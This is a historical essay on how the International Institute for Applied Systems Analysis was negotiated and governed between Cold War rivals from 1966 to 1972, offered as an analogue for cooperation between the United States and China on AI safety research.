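# The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis as a precedent for AI safety research between rival states

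## What IIASA is and why two rivals wanted it

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a research institute in Laxenburg, near Vienna. Scientific organisations from twelve countries signed its charter in London in October 1972. The Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland were the five from the East, and the other seven were the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan. The institute's researchers build mathematical models of problems that cross borders or that many countries share, such as energy supply, air pollution and ageing populations. IIASA is formally nongovernmental. Each country's member is an academy, committee or agency, though governments have supplied money through these bodies from the start. According to IIASA, its first purpose was scientific cooperation between East and West, and since the 1990s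 it has worked on global change more broadly.

IIASA's history bears on whether the United States and China could do some AI safety research together. This research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and on testing whether they are. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) uses historical analogues to argue that rivals can gain from cooperating on the safety of a sensitive technology. It also warns that some safety techniques improve a model's performance, so a country that shares one may strengthen its competitor. IIASA is an unusually complete analogue because the two superpowers did more than hold conferences and exchange data. They paid for a common institute and sent their researchers to work in the same building. Rindzevičiūtė (2016), in *The Power of Systems*, counts it as the first international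 think tank. But its founders deliberately kept to civilian problems, and AI does not divide so easily into civilian and military uses.

Systems analysis, the method in the institute's name, uses mathematical models to compare policies for large problems with many interacting parts. For example, widening the road over a town's jammed bridge makes driving faster, which tempts people out of the buses. The bus company loses fares and cuts its services, more people drive, and in a few years the bridge jams again. An analyst writes each of these links as an equation, such as how many travellers switch to the car for every minute saved or how many buses the company can run on a given income, and fits the equations to counts of real traffic. The analyst then runs the model separately with a wider road, a bus lane and a toll, and compares cost, travel time and fumes. The council still has to choose,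 but it can now see effects it would probably have missed by considering only the road.

Systems analysis grew out of the mathematics and electronic engineering of the Second World War. In the 1960s one of its main centers was the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that did much of its work for the military. But the calculations for a bridge are the same whether a city council or a communist ministry owns it. In a 1967 preliminary study for the future institute, RAND wrote that operations research, a close relative of systems analysis, had no Eastern and Western versions.

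### The two main histories

Most of what is available in English about IIASA's founding comes from two works. McDonald (1998) wrote one of them, *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, as a member of IIASA's staff, to draw lessons for similar ventures. He judges the institute a success. He acknowledges that he gives an American perspective, because American documents were far easier to get, and that no balanced history existed yet. He also interviewed Soviet participants, but in 1996, about 25 years after the events.

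Rindzevičiūtė worked in IIASA's own archive and in two Moscow archives, those of the Soviet economy and of the Academy of Sciences. Papers on the negotiations were scarce even in Moscow. Soviet officials had filed them under cooperation with the United States rather than under multilateral organisations, which suggests they saw the project mainly as a bilateral one. Her book is stronger on Soviet motives than on the American chronology. It dates the first European tour by the American envoy, McGeorge Bundy, to 1966, while McDonald dates it to May and June 1967. The later date must be right, since President Johnson gave Bundy the job only in December 1966. Riska-Campbell's *Bridging East and West* (2011), a 608-page study of the American side, treats the institute as a product of United States foreign policy.

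### Washington, 1966

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union led opposing nuclear-armed alliances in a divided Europe. Two features of that division matter for IIASA. Germany had split into two states, and the United States recognised only the western one. The Western allies also used a committee called CoCom to coordinate an embargo on selling the East any technology with military uses, including advanced computers.

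President Lyndon Johnson's answer to the division was "bridge-building", a policy of widening peaceful contacts with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He had used the image in a speech in May 1964, promising bridges of trade, ideas, visitors and humanitarian aid. Bundy (1964), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 304*, then asked the State Department to turn the phrase into a programme for each Eastern European country. (Memoranda in this series carried the president's instructions to his departments.)

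McDonald starts the story two years later, with *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* of 22 April 1966, which he says laid out the policy of bridge-building. The text only weakly supports that account. Nearly all of it concerns the part that NATO allies should have in planning for nuclear war, and the East comes up only near the end, in one clause requesting constructive political, diplomatic and economic initiatives. Still, that clause led a group under Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, to collect ideas. The group's report of 3 June suggested an East-West foundation or university, in Austria or an Eastern European country, to provide Western instruction in practical subjects such as agriculture, business administration and modern management.

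Francis Bator, the deputy national security adviser, soon proposed that Johnson announce an "East-West Institute of Management and Administration" in a speech to Austrian businessmen planned for 15 June in the White House Rose Garden. Johnson liked the idea, but Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, worried that an institute with Eastern members might undercut the American refusal to recognise East Germany. Rusk wanted to consult the NATO allies first and turn the plan into a joint Western proposal, and Johnson decided to wait.

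A second memorandum on the policy followed on 8 July. The Johnson Library catalogues it as *Memorandum # 352, Bridge Building* (1966), with Walt Rostow, another of Johnson's advisers, as contributor. Under it, Rusk was to propose specific forms of peaceful cooperation with the East, in consultation with allies, to help create an environment in which Germany and Europe could settle their division peacefully. The work led to a speech on 7 October in which Johnson announced seven new initiatives and reaffirmed two old ones, but the institute was not among them.

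Participants later remembered this differently. Raiffa, the institute's first Director, said in a 1992 talk that the project began with a 1966 speech in which Johnson called on American and Soviet scientists to work together on energy, the oceans and health. But Raiffa joined only in early 1967 and may have conflated the October speech with the December announcement. The documents that McDonald cites show that the proposal had stalled by then.

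Bator revived the idea in a memo of 30 November. He reminded Johnson of his first reaction, noted that nothing had happened since, and recommended checking quickly with NATO and then making an announcement. He now based the institute on the proposition that all advanced economies, "capitalist, socialist, communist", had trouble managing large enterprises efficiently. His examples were factories, cities, subways, air traffic, hospitals and water pollution. He advised against settling the details, because that would offend both allies and Eastern Europeans, and suggested that Bundy sound people out. Bundy had left the White House to run the Ford Foundation, a large American charity. Johnson agreed, provided that Rusk did too, and said he would telephone Bundy himself. The White House announced Bundy's appointment on 15 December. Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador, had told the Soviets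 in advance so that they would be more likely to respond favorably.

The change in the plan between June and November probably helped the idea more than the delay hurt it. Acheson's university would have had Western teachers and Eastern pupils, while Bator's institute would have brought the two sides together as colleagues with a common problem. A Soviet official could accept the institute without conceding that his country was behind.

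By August 1964, someone outside Washington had thought of such an institute too. The economist Wassily Leontief was arguing for an East-West centre for quantitative economics, and at a meeting in Moscow he proposed one in Vienna, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rindzevičiūtė thinks the eventual institute resembles this plan too closely for coincidence. That may be so, but Leontief had no real part in what followed. In 1969 he had to write to Bundy to ask whether the new institute would cover his subject.

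### What the Americans hoped for

Bridge-building was still a Cold War policy. American strategy since the late 1940s had been containment, the diplomat George Kennan's policy of holding Soviet power in check until it broke up or gradually mellowed. McDonald reads bridge-building as an addition to containment, since more contact would make the break-up safer or the mellowing quicker. A State Department paper on Eastern Europe explicitly gave the final dismantling of the Iron Curtain as the goal. Riska-Campbell's *Managing Systemic Convergence* also traces the policy to calculations of national security. The institute was a small part of the policy, alongside export credits, a civil air agreement and the exchange of cloud photographs from weather satellites.

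Sharing management methods with the Soviet Union risked strengthening an adversary's economy. Rindzevičiūtė suggests that American officials may have accepted this risk because they did not think the methods were neutral, whatever they said in public. Systems analysis and the sciences of decision-making had developed around individual choice, negotiation and markets, so Soviet planners who adopted them might also absorb some of the Western way of governing. In October 1972, the *New York Times* reported that officials in Washington privately saw the institute as a step towards liberalising the communist systems. The report gives her explanation some support because it confirms that officials hoped to change the Soviet system, but it is harder to tell whether they expected the mathematics to do this or simply years of contact with Westerners.

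### What the Soviets hoped for

The central Soviet figure was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology, which ran Soviet research policy and sought technology abroad. He was the son-in-law of the premier, Aleksei Kosygin. Gvishiani had studied Western management, and his book on the subject described the history of Russian management only in relation to American developments. In 1968 he told his Western counterparts that his government particularly wanted modern forecasting techniques for its planners.

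The Soviet Union had practical reasons to want systems analysis. It was opening up oil and gas fields in Siberia, its cities were growing, and the State Committee was trying to build a national network of computer centres to run the economy. Rindzevičiūtė found that Soviet leaders regarded systems analysis as almost magical, a method that had saved the Pentagon billions.

The Soviets also wanted American computers. State Committee officials believed that machines such as the IBM-360 could cut Soviet industry's lag behind the West by five to seven years, and in 1969 the government gave up on its own designs and decided to copy IBM's. In his memoirs Gvishiani admits he hoped the institute would give Soviet scholars access to computer technology that the embargo kept from them. Rindzevičiūtė still considers Moscow's interest in joint research sincere, and her evidence supports this, since the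 search for better planning methods went back to the late 1950s and had a large following among Soviet economists. She argues that methods and people could get past the embargo, which hardware could hardly do.

The Soviet Union also stood to gain prestige. It would sit beside the United States as an equal in the institute, and if East Germany could join on the same terms as West Germany, a Soviet ally that most of the West refused to recognise would gain prestige too. According to McDonald, top Soviet leaders would have found that very attractive.

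### Why different aims were enough

So Washington hoped that American methods would loosen the Soviet system, and Moscow hoped that they would make it work better. They could not both be entirely right, but neither had to convince the other before they started. Rindzevičiūtė thinks the Soviets understood the American strategy rather well and meant to use it to their own advantage. In her judgement, Gvishiani wanted exchanges across the Iron Curtain that he could control, and had no wish to weaken the regime.

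McDonald argues from this that negotiators need symmetry to sell an agreement at home, but that the differences between the parties are often what make the agreement possible. Here the main difference was that the Americans led the field and the Soviets wanted to catch up. Key people in both capitals accepted this and thought everyone would gain if the Soviets learned from the Americans. Others in both governments never wanted better understanding with the enemy, or preferred to spend the money on research at home.

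McDonald also thinks that a bridge between the rivals with no prospect of first-class research would very probably have failed, and that a good research programme with no promise of better relations would probably have failed too. He admits that the evidence for the second claim is weaker, partly because the Americans soon stopped writing about building bridges. The National Academy of Sciences' press release on the founding never mentioned that original aim.

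Bundy and Gvishiani opened the talks that led to IIASA's charter, and three other men did much of the work. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British prime minister, chaired the planning. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, replaced Bundy as chief American negotiator after Richard Nixon became president. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard specialist in the mathematics of decisions, served under both Bundy and Handler before he became IIASA's Director. He first heard of the project early in 1967, when Bundy telephoned to ask him to do some unpaid consulting.

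## How the founding agreement was reached, 1967 to 1972

### Bundy's tour and the Glassboro summit

Bundy spent the first months of 1967 finding out whether others wanted the institute. He talked to American professors, businessmen and congressmen, to the ambassadors of allied countries and to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 17 April he wrote to Bator that the idea was worth pursuing and that Moscow had invited him to visit. In May and June he went to London, Moscow, Paris, Bonn and Rome, and reported interest that ranged "from considerable to great". He later sent his account of the trip to many people in America and abroad for comment. McDonald notes that the account did not mention bridge-building at all, so a reader would have thought the plan was purely scientific.

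The next step came partly by chance. War broke out in the Middle East on 5 June, and Kosygin flew to New York for the UN debate. He and Johnson wanted to meet, but Tibor Vasko, who later signed the charter for Czechoslovakia, told IIASA that protocol ruled out both the White House and the UN building. The diplomats picked Glassboro, a college town in New Jersey about halfway between New York and Washington. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, the two leaders met privately three times, on 23 and 25 June, in the study of the college president's house. They disagreed about Vietnam, the Middle East and missile defence, but they came to like each other and spoke briefly about the institute.

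That short conversation won Kosygin's support for the project. According to Gvishiani's memoir, which Rindzevičiūtė uses, Kosygin came home enthusiastic and promised not to let the Soviet bureaucracy bury the idea. The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, then made Gvishiani its negotiator "unusually quickly". Gvishiani also wrote that he first heard of the institute from Kosygin after the summit. This is hard to believe, since Bundy had been in Moscow a few weeks earlier, and McDonald names Gvishiani as Bundy's counterpart there. McDonald thinks the institute might have come about without the Glassboro summit, but that the summit helped greatly in the early stages.

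### The German question

East Germany was the obvious obstacle because the West did not recognise it. West Germany opposed East Germany's full and equal membership of international institutions. If both German governments had signed a treaty to set up the institute, the West would implicitly have recognised East Germany. The Soviets did not want West Germany to join if East Germany, their ally, was excluded.

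Both sides put off the question of East Germany's membership. In August 1967 Bundy asked the White House whether he should warn the Soviets that the Americans could not treat the two Germanies alike. He was told not to, because working out a full American position would have held up the talks and West Germany was just starting its own version of bridge-building. In January 1968 Gvishiani made clear to Ambassador Thompson that he too wanted a way around the problem and would not press for East Germany's inclusion.

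The negotiators left governments out of the membership so that East and West Germany could both take part without recognising each other. Each country would join through a scientific body. By October 1971, the Max Planck Society represented West Germany and the German Academy of Sciences in East Berlin represented East Germany. Roger Levien, who had co-written the RAND study and became IIASA's second Director, later explained in *Science Diplomacy* that an intergovernmental institute meant a "diplomatic problem" and a nongovernmental one meant "no problem".

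The label was partly a fiction, because governments were going to pay. Raiffa admitted that its meaning was "not very clear". American money would go from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, to the institute through the National Academy of Sciences, which is formally outside the government. The negotiators also presented their own talks as unofficial. When Zuckerman, Handler, Gvishiani and a French official, Philippe Richer, met in London in December 1970, they described their meeting as "completely informal and unofficial", but all four then confirmed for the record that they had authority to negotiate for their governments.

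Gvishiani also liked this arrangement because it kept the project largely clear of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, which gave him more room in the talks and later made it easier for first-rate Soviet scientists to take part. McDonald bases this on a 1996 interview with Gvishiani and a 1987 letter from Bundy, and both men had some interest in praising an arrangement they had devised. But Bundy had noted the Soviet preference during the talks, when he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the Soviets had almost certainly taken a governmental decision but wanted to proceed in "what they choose to call a 'nongovernmental' way".

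The institute may not have needed to be nongovernmental to include East Germany. Gvishiani and his assistant Andrei Bykov both reported that Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor from 1969, told Harold Wilson after the founding that he would have supported East German participation even in an intergovernmental institute. But his government's conduct suggests otherwise. As late as 1972, it refused to sign a treaty about the institute's site if East Germany was involved. A treaty would have had even less chance in 1968, before Brandt became chancellor.

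### Sussex without the Soviets

Bundy wanted a small meeting of experts before anyone made a commitment. He encouraged the British to host it because he thought London might be the best home for the institute. In February 1968 Zuckerman sent invitations for a meeting that June at the University of Sussex. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany and Italy could each send four people, who would speak only for themselves.

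Gvishiani objected at once that Zuckerman had invited West Germans but no East Germans, and suggested that his own attendance might depend on a solution. Zuckerman hinted that Gvishiani could put an East German on the Soviet team, an arrangement Zuckerman had already cleared with the West German Foreign Ministry. That seemed to solve the problem, but just before the meeting Moscow cabled that nobody from the Soviet Union, Poland or East Germany would come, because of tension over Berlin. In October Gvishiani gave a slightly different explanation. Once it became known that a West German team was coming, he said, people had raised East German participation "to an unnecessary level of importance".

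The Westerners met anyway, from 16 to 20 June, and set up a planning group under Zuckerman to survey existing uses of systems analysis on civilian problems and draft firmer proposals. Raiffa remembered going home and thinking the project was dead until November, when Gvishiani sent a message asking, without apology, why nothing was happening. But letters McDonald cites show that Gvishiani wrote to Bundy on 12 July to stress Soviet interest, within days of receiving Zuckerman's report on the meeting.

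### Czechoslovakia and a new president

In August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, but this did not disrupt the talks. On 19 October Gvishiani met Zuckerman in Rome, together with Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who was starting the Club of Rome, a private circle concerned with the world's long-term problems. On 8 December the three men met Bundy in Vienna, where Zuckerman and Bundy accepted Gvishiani's main conditions that the institute be nongovernmental, scientific in spirit and open to other countries.

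The Soviets had stayed away from the Sussex seminar in June because of a dispute over who would take part, but the invasion in August did not keep anyone away from the project. This was probably because the project was still only a few men who wrote letters and occasionally met. They had no signed text, budget or announced date, so a Western government that wanted to punish Moscow would have gained nothing by stopping them. At Sussex, a list of national teams had raised the question of East Germany's status, the one issue on which Gvishiani could not give way. In Rome, he told Zuckerman and Peccei that the less politics the project involved, the less likely it was to run into the kind of problem that had kept the Soviets from Sussex.

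Richard Nixon's election was probably the greater danger, since the institute was Johnson's idea and the new president could have dropped it without anyone noticing. Bundy telephoned Kissinger on 7 February 1969, shortly before Nixon's first trip to Europe, and said the project would "probably die" if the president did not mention it there. If Nixon did mention it, Bundy said, it would become part of his own administration. Kissinger advised Nixon that month, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that the cost was small and the possible benefits fairly large. He added that Nixon need only tell Wilson in London that he was still considering the project. Nixon initialled his approval and added that he should just indicate agreement, because the matter was "not worth discussion".

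In early April Bundy saw Gvishiani in New York and came away convinced that the Soviet government had decided to join. Gvishiani, however, writes in his memoir that he and the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences still doubted in 1969 that the institute would ever exist. In a second memorandum to Nixon under the same title, Kissinger added the argument that the Soviets might misinterpret an American withdrawal. Nixon agreed to continue and to keep Bundy for the next round.

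Autio-Sarasmo (2013), in *Kylmää sotaa ja systeemianalyysiä*, a Finnish review of Riska-Campbell's history, stresses how much people who believed in a project, such as Bundy, could achieve despite the Cold War by pushing for it. The exchanges of early 1969 support this. Nixon had no strong feelings about the institute. It survived because Bundy knew whom to call and when, and because by then agreeing required little of the administration, while a refusal might have sent Moscow the wrong signal.

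### Moscow, and the handover to Handler

Bundy, Zuckerman and Peccei went to Moscow in July 1969, with Joseph Bower of the Harvard Business School. Raiffa said they achieved little until Gvishiani, Bundy and a few others went for a walk in the woods. On that walk they agreed which superpower would fill each of the two top posts, that the institute would be in Britain, and that it would work only in English, which was Gvishiani's own suggestion. Zuckerman's minutes left out the deal on the posts and the site.

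This omission mattered a few months later, when Bundy handed over the negotiations. In September he and Raiffa proposed to the board of the National Science Foundation that the foundation pay for American membership and the National Academy of Sciences manage it. Nixon instructed the foundation in October, and Handler, as the Academy's president, took over. Raiffa also gave a political reason for the change. He was in the room when Bundy and Kissinger agreed by telephone that a Republican administration would be embarrassed to have a man so closely tied to the Democrats sign for it. (Rindzevičiūtė dates the change to 1967, but Kissinger's memoranda rule that out.) Charles Maechling, who worked for Handler, told McDonald that nobody informed Handler of the Moscow deal and that Handler would not have felt bound by it. Handler's team happened to expect the same split of the top posts, so this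 did no harm, but the choice of Britain did not last.

The negotiators had hoped to bring the founding members together in November 1969, but they postponed the meeting because Brandt's new government needed time to confirm its own participation and accept East Germany's. When Handler toured Rome, Vienna and Moscow in May 1970, the two sides still disagreed on three points: where to put the institute, how much control its governing Council should have over the Director, and whether researchers should apply systems analysis to real problems or mainly refine its methods.

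Disputes over wording caused some of the delay. Raiffa had a folder from 1968 labelled "International Center for the Study of Problems Common to Advanced Industrialized Societies", and the Soviets objected to nearly every term in that title. He proposed "applied systems analysis" because nobody would know what it meant. The Soviets also wanted the phrase "advanced societies" removed from the charter, while the US State Department threatened to delay the funding if it was removed. Negotiators took six months to agree on "modern societies". The French foreign ministry, which checked the charter's wording near the end, then asked what "modern societies" meant, and the answer took another three months.

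### From two countries to twelve

Johnson had thought of the institute as a bridge between the United States and the Soviet bloc, but Bundy consulted the allies from the start. This fit American policy at the time, as Johnson's bridge-building, Riska-Campbell argues, had a strong multilateral side. According to McDonald, membership was widened because an institute with only Americans and Russians would have had less prestige and been more exposed to any quarrel between them. Raiffa said that Bundy and Gvishiani both saw the risk from such a quarrel.

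But widening the membership beyond the United States and the Soviet Union also raised the question of German representation. Once West Germany was to have a seat, Gvishiani asked for one for East Germany, and that request led to the institute's nongovernmental form.

By early 1971 the plan called for eight founding members. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* listed the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany on the other. Representatives of scientific bodies from all eight met in Paris on 11 and 12 October 1971 and went through the draft charter article by article. They agreed to invite Japan and Canada and, if both accepted, to invite Hungary and Bulgaria to keep the balance.

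Raiffa recalled that the Americans insisted on including Japan, because an institute for advanced industrial societies would look absurd without it, and that Zuckerman responded by asking why not Canada or Australia. Australia declined. Japan seemed to have declined too, even after Raiffa flew there to argue for joining, but about a month before the signing it cabled to ask where to send its money.

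Moscow still treated the project as mainly a matter between the two superpowers. Gvishiani wanted them to quietly keep control of the negotiations, which annoyed Zuckerman, who was formally in charge of the planning. Rindzevičiūtė found that Soviet officials drew up the list of Eastern members themselves and withheld it until the last moment. This may be why the negotiators in Paris expected Hungary but got Czechoslovakia.

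### Laxenburg against Fontainebleau

The site took longest to agree. RAND's study had recommended a country outside both military alliances, but for several years the American negotiators preferred London or Paris because they thought Vienna had too few good researchers and libraries to attract Western scientists. When Bundy's team asked American academics in 1969 where they would be willing to work, those who answered the question ranked Vienna very low, though McDonald cites only four replies. The Soviets wanted Vienna because it was neutral, close and cheap, it had other international organisations and few strikes, and the Austrian government was offering a building and tax privileges. Rindzevičiūtė writes that both superpowers preferred Vienna, but the letters and memoranda in McDonald's account show that the Americans accepted it only in 1972.

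Britain dropped out first, which Raiffa blamed on the British expulsion of about a hundred Soviet officials in September 1971. The expulsion must have ended Britain's bid, but the bid was already weak because by June West Germany had joined the Eastern countries in backing Vienna. When the negotiators met in Paris that October, only France and Austria were left.

France offered Fontainebleau, which had recently housed a NATO military headquarters. Raiffa admired the historic rooms and tapestries and asked whether the institute could put up blackboards, install computers and set up a library, but he was told that everything had to stay as it was. Austria offered a run-down palace at Laxenburg. Early in 1972 France withdrew Fontainebleau because the estimated cost of renovating it kept rising, and proposed a new building in another French city.

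East Germany's status then became a problem again. Austria had offered the institute exemption from taxes and customs duties. France could match this only through a formal agreement between governments, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one that included East Germany. France suggested that Poland and Italy sign a treaty from which the other countries would also benefit. According to Raiffa, the United States agreed, but West Germany refused until France offered it better terms in trade talks then under way. After West Germany agreed, Raiffa, who was about to become Director, started learning French.

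McDonald gives a different account of how the contest ended. By March 1972 Handler and Gvishiani were close to agreeing on Vienna, but they kept this quiet so that the French would continue improving their offer. Either nobody had told Raiffa, or the understanding was less firm than McDonald's account suggests. A few days before the vote, the French ambassador went to the White House to ask for more time. The site committee still met in London, and on 6 September it chose Laxenburg, near Vienna, in a divided vote. Laxenburg was much cheaper and needed no treaty. The negotiators had made the institute nongovernmental so that East Germany could take part, and that choice also helped determine its location.

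Before Austria was chosen, the National Academy of Sciences asked American scientists which country they preferred. The result was close, but many of those who chose France said they would not go to Austria at all. Raiffa attributed this to a perception of antisemitism there, which worried Jewish scientists in particular. He still thought Austria was the right choice.

### The signing in London

By the autumn the Soviets had also dropped their last reservation, which was about letting the Director alone appoint the leaders of research projects. McDonald thinks Gvishiani gave way because he had come to trust Raiffa. The founders met at the Royal Society in London on 3 and 4 October 1972.

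Gvishiani opened the Council's first meeting by announcing that English would be the official language. Rennie Whitehead, who signed for Canada, remembered most people being too stunned to object. They presumably knew nothing of the walk in the Moscow woods three years before. When the Soviet member began to speak in Russian, Gvishiani cut him off after a sentence. The French member then tried French, and Gvishiani told him that if the Russians could speak English, surely he could. Vasko told IIASA that he signed the charter "in a hurry in the corridor". He called the signing symbolic because the founders still had to add an annex about payments in local currencies, which changed the original wording.

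### Testing McDonald's explanations

McDonald argues that the talks needed both high-level political backing and the promise of good research, and that backing mattered more at the start and research more at the end. One negotiation cannot prove this, but Bundy's telephone call in February 1969 helps to test it. The call shows that the project could have failed if the president had not approved it, but also that minimal backing was enough, since Nixon did not think the subject worth a conversation.

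Sussex was the closest anyone came to testing research without the politics. The Westerners there had a scientific programme but no Soviets, and they discussed founding the institute on their own. Raiffa recalled their conclusion that "no one would take it seriously". McDonald does not use the episode, but it supports this half of his claim rather well, if Raiffa remembered it correctly after 24 years. The other half is plausible but untested, because nobody tried to build an East-West bridge without serious research.

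His point about timing is less convincing. Politics was still heavily involved in 1972, with an ambassador at the White House and a trade deal on offer. But by then it mostly created obstacles, whereas in 1967 the project had gained its sponsors through politics.

McDonald's other explanation is that the two sides agreed because they wanted different but compatible things. The best example, which he does not list, is the institute's nongovernmental form. Western governments wanted it so they would not have to recognise East Germany, and Gvishiani wanted it because it let East Germany join and kept his own Foreign Ministry out. The split of the top posts, which McDonald does list, also fits, since it was settled during a single walk.

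He also lists the Soviet interest in methods and the Western interest in applications, but this example is weak because it was an ordinary disagreement. The Soviets hesitated to go beyond methods at all, while the Westerners thought an institute without applications was not worth having. The question was still open after the Paris meeting of October 1971. The two sides also disagreed about the site. There could be only one, and money and tax law determined the choice.

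Complementary interests explain why both superpowers wanted an institute and why some of the terms came easily, but not how the negotiators got past their disagreements. They did that by compromising, choosing vague words or waiting. Waiting worked best on the question of Germany. Bundy and Gvishiani had both decided by January 1968 to leave it alone, and the two German states formally recognised each other eleven weeks after the founders signed in London.

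## Who decided and who paid

The founders needed rules that would prevent either superpower from running the institute alone and prevent the institute from being run against either one's wishes. In the talks, the Soviets and their allies usually asked for the member countries to have more control, while the Westerners usually asked for the Director to have more freedom. Most of the rules were compromises, and Raiffa soon found some of them too slow for daily work.

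### A Soviet chairman and an American Director

Bundy and Gvishiani reached an understanding in 1969 that Moscow would choose the chairman of the Council and Washington would choose the Director. McDonald found that in 1970 the Soviets wanted a fairly powerful Council, while the Americans wanted to leave the Director room to act. The posts were easy to divide because each side got the one whose powers it wanted to enlarge. But this made the charter harder to write, because any power the drafters moved from the Director to the Council also moved from an American to a body with a Soviet chairman.

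When Handler came to Moscow in May 1970, the Soviets also asked for a Soviet Deputy Director to balance the American. Raiffa eventually had two deputies, the Soviet academician Alex Letov and, for Western Europe, Wolf Häfele, whom the Max Planck Society recruited. Directors served three-year terms, so the Council never had to wait long to replace one. The understanding about the chair lapsed after the Cold War, and in July 1997 IIASA announced that an Austrian, Kurt Komarek, would be chairman (IIASA 1997).

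The 1970 drafts gave most countries less influence than they eventually got. Every country would sit in an advisory conference, but a smaller Council, with some permanent and some rotating seats, would make the decisions. McDonald thinks this structure looked a little like the United Nations, and that the different versions reflected a Soviet wish to keep important decisions with the two superpowers. In the end every member organisation had a seat on the Council, and the superpowers had to rely on the voting rule.

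The Council and the Director also had to share control of the research. Raiffa recalled that the Eastern Europeans and some Western countries wanted the Council to control the programme completely, while others wanted it to name broad areas and leave the details to the Director. Everyone agreed that a small institute should have only three or four projects, but they settled on seven or eight. Raiffa admitted that some later got "benign neglect".

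*Long-Range Policy Options for IIASA* (Raiffa 1974), which Raiffa wrote for the Council two years after the founding, shows how the two divided decisions. It sets out possible new activities, such as training courses and informal meetings of government science advisers, gives his opinion of each, and leaves the choice to the Council. Raiffa asked for a programme flexible enough to follow scientific opportunities. He wrote that he had first accepted so many projects only because it was politically expedient, but was beginning to see a scientific advantage in it. The smaller members also liked having many projects, since each could send people to the ones it cared about. The Council could still refuse him, and that year it turned down a summer meeting on the law of the sea.

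### Quotas and language

The Eastern countries proposed national hiring quotas and wanted each national organisation to have a strong say over who came from its country. The Western countries wanted the Director to do all the hiring. McDonald found only two remnants of the Eastern proposal in the signed Charter: two-thirds of the research scholars had to come from countries with a member organisation, and each member was entitled to have at least one scholar chosen from its nominees.

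These quotas were weak. Raiffa expected to start with 60 to 80 senior scientists. With 60, at least 40 had to come from member countries, which hardly restricted hiring because those countries included most of the world's large scientific powers. Each member's right to one scholar covered 12 of the 60 places, but members could only nominate candidates, and the Director chose among them. Still, the Charter gave members a right to nominate, and the Soviets soon used it much more than filling one place required.

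Language was the one large question on which the Soviets asked for less than they could have had, accepting English alone. Gvishiani's reason, as the Canadian signatory Whitehead remembered it, was that more international initiatives had failed because of arguments about language than for any other reason. His concern was reasonable, because if Russian had been added, the French, Germans, Italians and Japanese could all have made claims for their own languages. English also suited Gvishiani's aim of learning from the West, though it must have ruled out some good Soviet scientists who did not speak it.

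### Nine votes out of twelve

In 1970 both sides agreed that decisions should need a four-fifths majority. The plan at the time was for eight members, five Western and three Eastern, so a decision would have needed seven votes. Any two members, even Britain and France without either superpower, could have blocked it.

The draft charter that the negotiators discussed in Paris in October 1971 had a different rule. McDonald writes that Council decisions needed a simple majority, but also three-fourths of the founding members, which meant nine of the twelve. The seven Western founders would have needed at least two Eastern votes to pass anything, and the five Eastern founders would have needed at least four Western votes. Any four founders could have blocked a decision, so the East could have blocked one even if one of its five members voted in favour.

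McDonald does not make clear whether nine founders had to vote for a decision or only take part in making it. If they only had to take part, a bloc that wanted to stop a decision would have had to stay away, which is more public than voting no. Either way, the seven Western founders could not have reached nine on their own.

McDonald says the negotiators wanted equal representation for East and West, but the West always had two more members. The veto probably made this imbalance acceptable to Moscow. The rule counted only founders, so new members could not weaken either bloc's veto. This mattered because, as Raiffa recalled, there was a general feeling that the institute should grow to about 20 members. If the rule had instead required three-fourths of all members, and the eight newcomers had all come from outside the Soviet bloc, the other 15 would have had exactly enough votes to overrule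 the five Eastern members.

The Soviet Union could block decisions more reliably than the United States could. Each had one vote and needed three others to block a decision. Raiffa remembered the arrangement as majority voting, except on key issues, where the Soviets would "essentially have veto power". This was true as long as the Eastern European members voted with Moscow, which was a safe assumption in 1972. The Americans had six allies but could count on them less. West Germany, for example, had sided with the East over Vienna.

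The figure of nine comes from a draft written a year before the signing, and McDonald quotes the final Charter only on hiring. Raiffa remembers a special rule for key issues that differs slightly from the one in the draft. But he and McDonald agree that neither bloc could force an important decision on the other, and McDonald considers this critical to the founding.

According to Raiffa, the Council never used the voting system that the negotiators had spent years on. The only real vote he remembered was on the site, and the site committee took it before the Council existed. The Council's members instead talked until somebody found a formula they could all sign. Raiffa concluded that a charter is a contingency plan that people mostly ignore unless things go badly wrong. That seems right, but the veto may also help explain why nobody voted, since neither bloc had much reason to propose a decision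 that the other would block.

### A third each

According to Rindzevičiūtė, RAND's 1967 study estimated that an institute with a staff of 150 to 200 would cost $3 million to $5 million a year. The negotiators settled on $3 million. The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third, and the other members would split the rest equally.

With eight members, six countries would have shared the last million, at about $167,000 each. Expanding to twelve members would have reduced that to $100,000, because ten countries would have shared it. But Raiffa said countries that joined the plan later had to pay the same as the original six. If so, nobody's dues fell, and the budget grew to about $3.67 million.

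| | Each superpower | Each other member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight members | $1,000,000 | $167,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Twelve members, ten sharing the last third | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Twelve members, newcomers paying the old rate | $1,000,000 | $167,000 | $3,670,000 |

Rindzevičiūtė writes that the ten smaller members together paid as much as one superpower, which fits the second row of the table. Raiffa had to run the institute on this money, so his version, in the third row, may well be more accurate.

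The negotiators also considered dues based on ability to pay, measured by national income or science spending. East Germany and Poland would have paid less that way, but McDonald found that even they preferred equal shares because these were clearer and more stable. East Germany also insisted on paying as much as West Germany, presumably because equal dues supported its claim to equal status. Raiffa noted that with equal shares, Bulgaria paid the same as Japan.

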